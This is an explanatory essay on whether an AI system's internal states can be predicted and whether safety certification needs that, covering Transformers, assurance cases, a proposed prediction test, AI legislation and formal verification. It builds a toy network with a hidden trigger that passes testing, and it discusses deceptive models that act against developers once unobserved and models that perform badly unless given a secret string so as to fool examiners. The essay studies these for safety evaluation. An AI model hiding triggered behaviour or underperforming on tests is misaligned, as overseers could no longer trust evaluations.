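# Can an AI system's internal states be known in advance, and does safety certification need them to be?

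## What internal states are and what a safety certificate claims

The internal state of an AI system is the set of values it holds while it computes. Safety certification is a formal judgement, by the body responsible for it, that a system meets stated safety requirements in a stated range of circumstances. Such bodies assessed flight controls and reactor shutdown systems long before developers proposed using neural networks in machines of that kind. That proposal raises the question of what developers should know about an AI system before it runs. One very demanding answer is that they should be able to predict its internal state in every situation. Whether anyone could do that, and whether certification requires it, depends first on what an internal state is. The internal states of language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a good example.

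### From a prompt to the next token

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Most current models use a design called the Transformer. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive tool that traces the computation in GPT-2, a small early model. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. One of the paper's examples, "Data visualization empowers", becomes four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In an illustration from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on controlling such models, "cat"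 has the number 1777, and its vector begins with 0.41 and ends with 0.97. A second table adds information about the token's position in the text.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with an operation called attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. It compares each token's query only with the keys of that token and earlier tokens. The closer the match, the more of the corresponding value it mixes into the token's vector. A smaller network inside the layer then transforms each vector separately. The vector for "powers" therefore leaves the first layer altered by "Data" and "visualization", and each further layer alters it again.

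After the last layer the network multiplies the final token's vector by one more table of numbers, which yields a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function with the name softmax turns scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens and T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature piles the probability onto the leading candidates and a high one spreads it out. In one example from Cho and colleagues with five candidates, "visualize" has a probability of 73.27% at a low temperature and 22.26% at a high one, while "easily", at the bottom of the list, goes from 2.20% to 18.68%. The scores are the same in both cases.

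Finally, a program picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The network then repeats its computation on the longer text. A paragraph takes many rounds, and a random draw in the first changes the input to all the others.

### Weights and internal states

The weights are the numbers in the lookup tables and the multipliers inside the layers. Training fixes them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the vectors, attention scores and everything else the network computes between the prompt and the probabilities, and they are new for each input. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to the compiled file of an ordinary program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. A person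 can have a complete copy of a word processor without knowing what will be in its memory next week, because that depends on what somebody types.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, 43 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. It can process a text of up to one million tokens. For each token, the vectors that enter the layers contain 43 × 4,096 = 176,128 numbers in total, not counting values computed inside the layers. Each layer also has 256 small sub-networks, of which only six process any given token, and one more that processes every token, so about 13 billion of the weights are used for each token. In most layers the choice of the six depends on the token's current vector, so that choice is part of the internal state, although the weights themselves stay fixed.

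Part of the state also remains after the round that produced it. Later tokens need the keys and values of earlier ones, so the system stores them in a key–value cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer DeepSeek model in which the part of the cache that covers the whole text takes 890 bytes per token, or 890 million bytes for a million tokens. Operators can keep cached values on disk and reuse them when another request begins with the same text, in which case some of the state is older than the request. V4.1-Flash stores only some of these values long term and recomputes the rest approximately from a short stretch of recent text, with a negligible loss in performance according to DeepSeek. After a reload, its values may therefore differ slightly from those a full computation would have given.

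On real hardware, the weights and the input determine every activation almost exactly, apart from the effect of choosing tokens at random. Small differences remain because computers round the results of additions, so the order in which a chip adds a long column of numbers can change the last digits. With common software, that order can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same moment. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the standard routines with custom ones, so that the output for a token is identical to the last bit wherever the token sits in a batch of requests. Such routines make the internal state an exactly repeatable function of the weights and the input.

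### A network with two units

The same distinctions hold in a network small enough to compute by hand. Its input x is a number between −1 and 1. Two units compute

h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x)

and the output is y = h1 + h2. The operation max(0, ·) lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as a very popular building block of modern networks, where it goes by the name of rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The weights here are 1 and −1 on the way into the units and 1 and 1 on the way out.

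For x = 0.4, the first unit gives max(0, 0.4) = 0.4 and the second gives max(0, −0.4) = 0, so y = 0.4. For x = −0.7, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.7, so y = 0.7. The output always equals |x|, the absolute value of x. The internal state is the pair (h1, h2), which was (0.4, 0) for the first input and (0, 0.7) for the second, with the same weights.

Behaviour, meaning what the system outputs or does as seen from outside, is also distinct from its internal state. The inputs 0.7 and −0.7 put the network in different states, (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.7), but both produce the output 0.7, so an observer who sees only outputs cannot tell the two states apart.

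### Before training, before use, during use

Knowing a system's internal state "in advance" could mean knowing it before training or at some later stage. Before training, the weights do not exist, but the developers can already know a few things about the states to come from the design, the data and the training procedure. If the two-unit network were still untrained, nobody could say what h1 would be at x = 0.4, but they would know that neither unit could ever output a negative number, because max(0, ·) is never negative. Designers of large models sometimes set such limits on purpose. DeepSeek kept one group of intermediate values between −10 and 10 throughout the training of its V4 models to keep training stable.

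Developers also forecast a model's performance at this stage. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field devoted to anticipating how AI systems will perform, describes a company that wants to estimate how good a language model will be from the computation, data and number of weights it plans to use. The estimate covers test scores but not individual activations.

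After training and before use, the weights are stored in a file, and the developers can run the network on any input and record every activation. For the two-unit network, they can also write down the state for every input x: (x, 0) when x is zero or more, and (0, −x) when x is less than zero. They do not yet know which inputs users and surroundings will supply. A certifier who has to approve a system before it goes into service decides at this stage.

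During use, an internal state arises when the system processes a particular input. Operators can record activations as they arise and can attach a run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the system and can switch it to a safe fallback. A monitor that relies on activations can check them only once the network has computed them. Some prediction is still possible between a request and its answer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of moderation software that estimates from the prompt whether a model's reply would break the provider's rules, and rejects the prompt if so. Such prediction is harder with models that call search engines or run code in the middle of a task, because the results also become input and do not exist when the task starts.

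### What a certificate contains

Suppose a company wants a robot controlled by a neural network to carry goods through a plant where people work. (Albarghouthi uses a robot like this to explain what safety means for a network.) A certificate of operational safety for the robot would rest on a claim, for instance that it will not injure anyone while moving goods in the main hall.

The claim rests on a list of hazards. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm or some other undesired outcome. For example, the robot might drive too fast near a worker or stray into a dangerous part of the plant. Engineers try to remove each hazard or, failing that, reduce its effects, but their measures tend to add new hazards to the list. In the paper's example, a fire-suppression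 system addresses the hazard of fire, but the system can itself fail, and that failure must be added to the list.

The claim holds only under stated operating conditions, which are the circumstances in which the company may use the robot. They might cover the lighting, the state of the floor, the loads and the number of people nearby. A robot certified for the hall is not certified for the car park. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assumptions about a system's environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the engineering effort.

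A safety certificate includes a tolerated failure rate, so the certifier does not have to promise that nothing will ever go wrong. Industries set this rate in different ways and at different levels. For commercial aircraft, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a rate of no more than about one such failure in a billion flight hours.

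The evidence consists of tests, measurements, mathematical analysis and records of how the developers built the system. Test results do not by themselves support a claim about injuries, so the developers write an argument that links the two. Bloomfield and Rushby call the whole structure an assurance case, and an assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims support it, and observations or proofs support those. For the robot, the developers might argue in one branch that the speed limit is low enough to prevent injury in this hall, and in another that the software enforces the limit. In a further branch, they have to show that anything else in the software, such as unused parts of an included library, does no harm. Statements about internal states could appear in such a case as claims or as evidence, or not at all.

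Finally, an organisation has to be accountable for the judgement, and it can usually withdraw its permission. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that the self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian for several yards. A human-driven car had thrown the pedestrian under the Cruise car's wheels.

### Specification, property and invariant

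"The robot will not injure anyone" is a statement about people and machines in a hall, and no one can check it against a network's arithmetic until somebody has turned it into a statement about the system. That more precise statement of what a system must or must not do is a specification. Albarghouthi writes specifications in two parts, a precondition that picks out a set of inputs and a postcondition that the output has to satisfy for all of them. For the robot, one specification might read: whenever there is an obstacle to the right, the network's output is not "move right". For the two-unit network, with f standing for the function it computes, one could write

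{ −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 } y ← f(x) { y ≤ 1.5 }

which requires that the output never exceed 1.5 as long as the input stays in its range.

A property is a statement about a system that is either true or false. For example, "the output never exceeds 1.5" is a true property of the two-unit network. A single counterexample is enough to show that such a property is false. *Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on proving properties of networks, uses a toy network with two inputs, here called a and b, and the output −max(0, 2a) + max(0, a − b). The property "the output always stays above −0.5" is false for this network, since a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 give −0.6 + 0 = −0.6.

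An invariant is a property that holds in every state a system can reach. In the two-unit network, at least one of h1 and h2 is always zero, because h2 is zero when x is positive, h1 is zero when x is negative, and both are zero when x = 0. The properties in Albarghouthi's textbook concern only inputs and outputs, whereas this invariant concerns internal values. It covers infinitely many states. A person who knows it can rule out the state (0.4, 0.7), but cannot tell which of the remaining states the network will be in when the next input arrives.

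## The demand to predict every internal state, and the argument for it

Taken literally, the demand is that nobody should certify an AI system as safe to operate unless its developers can say beforehand what its internal state will be in every situation. "Beforehand" means after training and before use, when the certifier has to decide. "Every situation" means every input, or sequence of inputs, that can arise under the stated operating conditions.

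A milder goal is easier to find in print. *We have no science of safe AI*, by Janků, Reddel and colleagues, says that AI models should behave predictably and reliably "under a wide range of conditions", so that people can anticipate their actions. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the paper's four authors, has also argued that people cannot fully predict the actions of a system more intelligent than they are. The milder goal concerns what a model does under many but not all conditions, whereas the literal demand covers every value inside the system. How hard the literal demand is to meet depends on what it means to know a state.

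### Four ways to know a state

The most direct way to learn a state in advance is to run the system and record its activations. If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable and any random choices of tokens come out the same, the same input will produce the same state in service. For almost every neural network, developers can therefore meet the demand for any one input that somebody names. They cannot meet it for all inputs in this way, because they would have to run the system on every text a user might type or every scene a robot's camera might record. Hardly any network has had its states determined for every possible input.

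Predicting without running the system means reaching the answer without doing the network's own arithmetic. A person who knows that the two-unit network computes |x| can predict the output for −0.7 without working out h1 or h2, and can tell from the minus sign alone that h1 will be zero. This shortcut saves hardly any work. In a network with billions of weights, a shortcut would have to replace billions of multiplications with something a person could follow, so anyone who found one would have understood some regularity in the network. Such predictions may be approximate, in which case someone must decide how large an error is acceptable.

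Understanding a state means being able to say what it represents. In the two-unit network, h1 represents how far the input is above zero, and h2 how far it is below. A person who has only the numbers does not know this, just as a reader cannot learn anything about cats from 0.41, the first entry in the vector for "cat". Janků and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests a medical diagnosis. If it is interpretable, doctors can see which symptoms influenced the suggestion. People can sometimes understand a state without being able to predict it. Engineers might establish that a certain unit in a robot's network responds to obstacles on the right, yet be unable to predict its value at ten o'clock tomorrow.

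Finally, developers can bound the states, which means establishing limits that hold for every reachable state and rule out the bad ones. Suppose the bad states of the two-unit network are those in which h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5. For inputs between −1 and 1, neither unit can exceed 1, but that limit alone still allows a sum of 2. Adding the invariant that at least one unit is always zero lowers the maximum sum to 1, which rules out the bad states. Developers can establish this without working out the state for any particular input.

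### The argument and its missing premise

The argument for the demand has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A certificate must cover every circumstance in which people may use the system.
2. A system's internal states fix its behaviour.
3. Therefore, a certifier must know the internal state in every circumstance.

The premise about coverage is true in a weaker sense than it seems. A certificate for the delivery robot covers the whole main hall, but it allows a certain failure rate. The certifier does not need to know the outcome in every dangerous circumstance if it can show that such circumstances are rare enough.

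The claim that internal states determine behaviour is nearly right. A language model's next token also depends on the sampling temperature and a random draw. A robot's network produces a motor command, but whether the command hurts anyone depends on the floor, the load and the people nearby.

Even if both premises held without qualification, the conclusion would not follow from them. Let s(x) be the state that input x produces, and let g(s) be the behaviour that follows from state s. The certifier has to establish that

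g(s(x)) is acceptable for every x within the operating conditions.

Knowing s(x) for every x helps only someone who also knows g and has a definition of "acceptable". A certifier can sometimes establish that g(s(x)) is acceptable for every x without knowing s(x) for any x, for instance if g(s) is acceptable for every state the system could hold. The argument therefore also needs the premise that nobody can know that a system's behaviour is acceptable without knowing the states behind it. Two thought experiments show that this premise is far from generally true.

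### The book of states and the sealed lamp

Suppose the makers of the delivery robot give the certifier a book that lists every input the robot's sensors can deliver in the main hall, along with the exact value of every activation for each input. The book meets the literal demand, but its pages contain only numbers, and the certifier can't tell from them whether the robot is about to stop or drive into somebody.

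To use the book, the certifier needs a rule that separates harmless states from dangerous ones. The makers might add a column with the motor command that each state produces. The certifier could then check each row to confirm that the command is never "move right" when there is an obstacle on the right. But this check uses only the inputs and the commands, so the certifier would reach the same verdict without the activations. Complete knowledge of the states is therefore not sufficient for certification, and it is unnecessary for someone who already knows the behaviour completely.

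Suppose a sealed device can do nothing except light either a red lamp or a green lamp. It may contain a network with billions of weights, and the certifier knows nothing about the network's states. The certifier can still conclude that the device can't injure a person sitting next to it, because both lights are harmless and no internal state leads to anything else. The certifier does need to know some facts about the hardware, for example that the casing stays cool and that there is no motor or radio inside. These facts limit what the device can do, whatever state it is in.

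The verdict depends on how the device is used. If the lamps direct trains at a junction, a green light at the wrong moment can kill people. The certifier then has to know that the device never shows green while another train is on the track, and the short list of possible outputs is no longer enough. A separate switch that cuts power to the green lamp whenever a sensor detects a train would be enough, again without any knowledge of the device's internal states. Without such a switch, the certifier needs evidence about what makes the device light one lamp rather than another.

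A chatbot resembles a device with an enormous number of lamps, one for each text it could produce, and some of those texts can do harm. An AI agent that can run code or transfer money has even more outputs that can do harm. The certifier of such a system has to rely on evidence about which outputs occur under which conditions, usually from testing.

### Hidden triggers

The best case for looking inside a system is that good behaviour in tests can hide a rare exception. Three more units are enough to put one into the two-unit network:

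u1 = max(0, x − 0.6183)

u2 = max(0, 0.6183 − x)

t = max(0, 0.001 − u1 − u2)

The new output is y = h1 + h2 + 2000t. The sum u1 + u2 is the distance between x and 0.6183, so t is zero and the network still computes |x| unless x is within 0.001 of 0.6183. At x = 0.6183, t is 0.001 and the output is 0.6183 + 2 = 2.6183, above the specification's limit of 1.5.

A tester who runs the altered network on every hundredth from −1 to 1 gets the correct absolute value in all 201 tests. The original network gives identical outputs on those inputs, so any verdict based on those outputs alone must be the same for both networks. It is wrong for one of them, because the altered network can exceed 1.5 and the original never does. A thousand random inputs from the same range would have about a 57% chance of missing every forbidden output. A finer grid would catch this particular trigger. When the input is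 text, though, a trigger can be a long phrase that no tester would think of, and no practical number of tests can rule that out.

An inspector who looks inside the small network can easily spot the trigger, because the numbers 0.6183 and 2000 are visible there. The inspector only has to see that t can become positive and what then happens to the output. Working out t for every x would add nothing. Hidden triggers are therefore a strong reason to understand a network or to bound its states, and a much weaker reason to predict each state. In a model with hundreds of billions of weights, no single number would stand out like this, so inspection becomes very hard, but predicting every state does not become any easier.

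A run-time monitor that replaces any output above 1.5 with 1.5 would also make the altered network meet its specification, even if nobody inspected the network or found the trigger. This works where somebody can define the dangerous outputs in advance, which is simple when the output is a number but difficult when it is a paragraph of advice.

### Turner's prediction test

In 2023 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, suggested making prediction a condition for approving language models. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* describes a test in which a government gives the developers a set of prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developers have to state the model's probabilities for the next token. They may not run the model, and they may use other AI systems to help only if they can predict those systems' outputs to the same standard. They must succeed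 on hundreds of varied prompts, with new ones for every attempt.

The predictions need not be perfect. The test has a fixed tolerance for errors in the logarithm of the probability, averaged over the prompts. The government could give more weight to prompts on important subjects, such as attempts to turn the model into an autonomous agent. Turner leaves the exact formula open. In a simple version, the error for one token would be

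|ln p − ln q|

where p is the model's probability and q is the developers' prediction. If the model gives "visualize" a probability of 73.27% and the developers predicted 60%, the error is 0.20. If they predicted 20%, it is 1.30. A prediction that is wrong by a factor of two costs 0.69 whether the token is common or rare, so developers could not pass by guessing the favourite and ignoring the rest. Turner also considered grading only the most probable tokens.

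The test requires much less than the literal demand to predict every internal state, since it covers only outputs on a sample of prompts and allows a margin for error. But Turner suspected that nobody could predict outputs so precisely without at least an implicit model of the circuits that produce them. The test would also give companies an incentive to build more predictable models and to support research into how models work. A company that claimed to have changed an approved model only slightly could show this by predicting the new version's outputs. Turner also explained why anyone would want a model they can simulate by hand. Developers would labour over a few hundred predictions to get permission for millions of runs.

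An obvious objection is that no one could pass the test. Turner thought that even a two-layer model with 6.3 million weights would probably be too hard to predict without serious effort and a solution to superposition, the tendency of networks to store more concepts than they have units by using overlapping patterns. One commenter pointed out that a program for reading handwritten digits would also fail, because nobody can say whether it will mistake a badly drawn 9 for an 8. Turner was content with a rule that kept companies from training new frontier models for a long time, but shared the worry that even people who understood a model deeply might be unable to pass, and so did not campaign for the test as it stood. Regulators might start with a generous error tolerance and tighten it over the years. They might also ask developers to predict only which algorithm a model will write in a programming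 task, but Turner considered that far too easy.

Predictions that are good on ordinary text may also fail in the cases that matter. One commenter imagined a deceptive system that predicts web text faithfully in training to serve some other aim. Developers could forecast its outputs on ordinary prompts with any good method for predicting web text, without knowing how the system really works. Their forecasts would fail as soon as the system recognised a good opportunity to act against the developers. Turner conceded that passing the test was not sufficient for safety and corrected the post in June 2023. Turner replied that in practice developers would work up from smaller models that they had already predicted, and that exact probabilities would reveal some information about a network's internals. But Turner did not know how much, and agreed that 200 correct predictions might be compatible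 with many different algorithms.

Turner then suggested a harder variant, in which examiners would alter activations while the model runs and developers would have to predict the effect on the output. Examiners might, for instance, set part of the attention operation to zero or insert activations from another prompt. Developers could not predict the effects from statistics about web text alone. This version comes closest to testing what developers know about internal states, and unlike the book of states, it would test whether they know what the states do.

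Companies might also build models specifically to pass the test. One commenter proposed training a model to perform very badly unless a secret string precedes the prompt. The government would not have the string, so it would examine only the weak version, which the developers could easily predict. The commenter compared this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Turner admitted that the secret string was a concern. Another commenter suggested training a model to rely on simple statistics about which word tends to follow which. This worried Turner less because the model would perform much worse.

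Developers could pass the test honestly with an unsafe model. One reader noted that developers who can reliably predict that their model will cause harm would meet the standard, and Turner agreed that the test covers only predictability. As with the book of states, someone still has to judge whether the predicted behaviour is acceptable.

In March 2024 Turner withdrew the endorsement in a one-line note at the top of the post, saying he had realised that he did not believe in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training in order to pursue different goals later. The test is hard to defend whether or not models hide their aims. If they don't, ordinary tests of behaviour are better evidence and regulators have less need of such a demanding substitute. If they do, predictions on ordinary prompts are least reliable where they matter most. The secret string is a separate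 problem because it involves deception by the company, so doubts about deceptive models do not remove it.

### What current proposals would require

Proposals for AI legislation differ in how much someone must know about a system before it may operate. MIT physicist Max Tegmark sets a high standard in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He would make artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, illegal without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones. He compares it to drugs, which companies may not sell without figures on how many patients suffer bad side effects.

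The provable version belongs to a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. A person writes a specification, a powerful AI system produces a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof. Tegmark mentions a proof checker of only 350 lines. In a small demonstration, Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, extracted the algorithm it had learned as Python code, and proved that this code adds all numbers correctly. The proof is about the extracted code, which can replace the network, so nobody has to know the network's activations. A figure like those for drugs requires even less knowledge of the system's internal states. A clinical trial can establish how often a side effect occurs without a full account of what happens in any patient's cells.

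ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes barring companies from developing or deploying a system without a safety case, which ControlAI describes as robust arguments for why the system will not use dangerous capabilities. The rule is meant to keep systems "predictable and controllable", but the regulator would judge the argument and would not require a number or set a prediction test. It could revoke the licences of companies that broke the rule and delete their systems.

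Some types of such arguments depend more on knowledge of internal states than others. Janků and colleagues distinguish four types. Developers can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy although it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, they might defer to credible AI advisers. The sealed lamp would get its certificate because it is unable to cause a catastrophe. Knowledge of internal states matters most when developers argue that a capable system is trustworthy, because a single hidden trigger would defeat that argument.

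The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Senate bill 5493, would mainly require officials to know what a system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on other systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

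The bill would also outlaw "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans. Del Schlangen, in a critical article for Reason in November 2026, notes that the bill lists six of them, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. The summary contains no requirement to predict outputs or internal states, though the department could add one when it writes its rules. A system with a forbidden trait would be banned even if its developers could predict every activation. The bill is thus the strictest of these proposals in what it forbids, although it requires less knowledge of a system than Tegmark's bounds do. The trick with the secret string would also work against it,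 because a model that hides its abilities can pass a test for them.

The rules proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would require about as much knowledge as the bill, or slightly less. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole field. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators working inside the companies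 would have roughly the same access as employees.

Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small, which is close to the idea of a tolerated failure rate. He also says keeping control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it. But under the five principles as Stanton reports them, a company could win approval without predicting any internal state.

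## Whether the states of a large model can be listed

The certifier's book of states was imaginary, but for a language model simple multiplication shows how long such a book would have to be.

### Counting prompts and states

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, somewhat fewer than V4-Flash. There are 100,000 prompts of one token, 10^10 prompts of two tokens, and

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

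prompts of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words of English. A computer that had run a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36 of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish hardly helps. If only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, 10^1,000 prompts would remain. The certifier can't safely leave it out anyway, because users can type gibberish and a hidden trigger might consist of it. Robots pose the same problem. A tiny grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^24,082 possible versions.

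There are even more conceivable internal states. Each vector entering a layer of V4-Flash has 4,096 numbers. If each number is sixteen bits long, the vector has 2^65,536 possible values, or about 10^19,728. Almost none of these values can occur with prompts of 1,000 tokens. A deterministic model, meaning one whose input fixes everything it computes, reaches at most one state per input. Those prompts can therefore produce at most 10^5,000 different vectors at any given place in the network, which is fewer than one in 10^14,728 of the conceivable ones.

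Different prompts seldom lead to the same state, so overlap would do little to shorten the list. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely give different final vectors in standard Transformers. Two prompts can share a vector only if the weights satisfy an exact equation. Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of satisfying it, and ordinary training does not lead them to satisfy it. The researchers also checked real models by comparing the vectors of 100,000 prompts, which made about 5 billion pairs. They then added each token in the vocabulary to the ten prompts with the closest vectors and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Neither test found two identical vectors. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2's activations without error.

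The theorem assumes exact real numbers, though, and a vector of sixteen-bit numbers has only finitely many possible values. Once prompts reach 3,946 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible values of one vector, so some prompts must produce the same vector. There are more possible complete states, because the complete state also includes the stored keys and values for earlier tokens and grows with the prompt. For practical purposes, a list of states would be about as long as a list of inputs.

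### What enlarges the count in use

At a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the most probable token, the prompt should determine the whole reply. When tokens are drawn at random, one prompt can lead to a vast number of replies. There are 10^10,000 possible combinations of a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply. The number of possible texts grows with context length, reaching about 10^5,100,000 at V4-Flash's full length of a million tokens.

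Tools add their results to the text, and the same search may return different results tomorrow. Adding other agents multiplies the number of possible states. If each of two agents can be in 10^5,000 states, the pair can be in up to 10^10,000 and a group of ten in up to 10^50,000. Messages between them rule out some combinations, but identifying those requires analysing how the agents interact.

A million tests on 1,000-token prompts would cover one prompt in 10^4,994. Certification would be impossible if it required checking every case, but engineers have long certified devices with far too many cases to check.

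### An adder with 2^128 inputs

A 64-bit adder is a circuit that adds two whole numbers of 64 binary digits each. It has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years, but a proof that the adder is always right fits on half a page.

The circuit works like addition on paper. At each position, counted from 0 on the right, a small sub-circuit takes one bit from each number, a_n and b_n, and a carry c_n from the position to its right. It puts out a sum bit s_n and a new carry c_(n+1), and it is correct if

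a_n + b_n + c_n = s_n + 2c_(n+1)

Three input bits have only eight combinations, so an engineer can check all of them. For example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 should give a sum bit of 1 and a carry bit of 1.

Now let A_n, B_n and S_n be the numbers formed by the lowest n bits of the two inputs and of the sum. The claim to prove is

A_n + B_n = S_n + 2^n c_n

For n = 0, both sides are zero, because there is no carry into the first position. If the claim holds for some n, then one more position gives

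A_(n+1) + B_(n+1) = S_n + 2^n (a_n + b_n + c_n)

= S_n + 2^n (s_n + 2c_(n+1))

= S_(n+1) + 2^(n+1) c_(n+1)

so it also holds for n + 1. By induction it holds for n = 64. Eight checks and a few lines of algebra cover every pair of inputs. The carries are the adder's internal state, and someone who relies on the proof has no idea which of them will be 1 in tomorrow's additions.

### State explosion and symbolic model checking

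Most circuits also have memory, so their next state depends on their present one as well as on new input. Chip designers traditionally simulated such circuits. As Clarke, McMillan and colleagues point out in an overview of the field, exhaustive simulation is too expensive and partial simulation can miss important events. Model checking is an automatic alternative. A program starts from a system's initial states, finds every state the system can reach, and checks a property in all of them. The search must end if the number of states is finite. (With unlimited memory it may never end, and some questions about such programs are undecidable.)

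Early model checkers kept the states in a table, which quickly became too large. Ten components with ten states each have 10^10 possible combinations, and each further component multiplies the number by ten. Computer scientists call this growth the state-explosion problem. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) reported in *Symbolic Model Checking* that methods that listed states one by one could handle at most 10^8 states, while their own method handled more than 10^20.

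The method replaces the table with formulas. A state is a row of bits, and a formula over those bits describes the set of all states for which it is true. The short formula "the last bit is 0" describes half the states of a 128-bit memory, about 1.7 × 10^38 states. The program stores each formula as a binary decision diagram, a branching graph that tests one bit after another and ends in "true" or "false". Branches that continue in the same way share the rest of the graph, so a huge set may need only a small diagram.

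The program finds and checks the reachable states without handling any state individually. It starts with the diagram for the initial states, computes the diagram for all states one step further on, merges the two, and repeats. Once the merged diagram stops changing, it describes every reachable state, and the program can check whether any bad state is among them.

Burch and colleagues tried this on simple pipelines, circuits that read two numbers from a small memory, combine them and write back the result. With 12 bits per number, a pipeline had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. Applying the method to an 8-bit version took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time, with a diagram of 42,000 nodes. The diagram grew only in proportion to the number of bits, while the number of states grew exponentially.

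The reason is the regular structure that also makes the adder's proof short. Apart from a few control signals, only a carry passes from one bit position to the next, so the diagram can treat the positions almost separately. Burch and colleagues said that the method does not work for every circuit. If the pipeline could also multiply, much more information would pass between positions and the diagram would soon become unmanageable. A multiplier can be harder to verify than an adder with as many inputs, so the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify.

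### Whether trained networks have such structure

A Transformer has some regularity, since it applies the same weights at every position in the text. But it has no narrow channel like the carry in addition. In a large model, each number in a new vector can depend on thousands of others. Attention also multiplies vectors together, and multiplication is what made the decision diagrams too large. Training selects the weights for performance, without requiring a pattern that would keep proofs short. People who prove properties of a network for every input in a range therefore mostly use other representations, such as bounds on its numbers.

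Networks do learn some usable structure. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small Transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 inputs, or about 17 million, so the researchers could run every one and prove the exact accuracy that way. They also worked out how the networks do the task. A network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step of one, and then copies the number that gets the most attention. With this knowledge they could write proofs that skip most of the inputs. The averages for three of the proofs show what they gained and lost:

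| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the learned algorithm | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is sixteen times shorter again but guarantees much less, even though the networks are just as accurate. The loss comes from small leftovers in the weights that look like noise. Nobody can say how these leftovers combine, so the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. With more components, the worst case grows quickly until the guarantee is worthless.

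These networks have one layer and only compare four numbers. Researchers also had to write a proof by hand for each model and task, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes as the key bottleneck. The paper outlines how such proofs could in principle be built from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that separates activations into features, but this guarantee also weakens where several features meet in one unit. So trained networks can have structure that shortens a proof, but nobody has found enough of it in a large language model to shorten a proof the way the carry does for the adder.

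### Why one prompt can lead to different states

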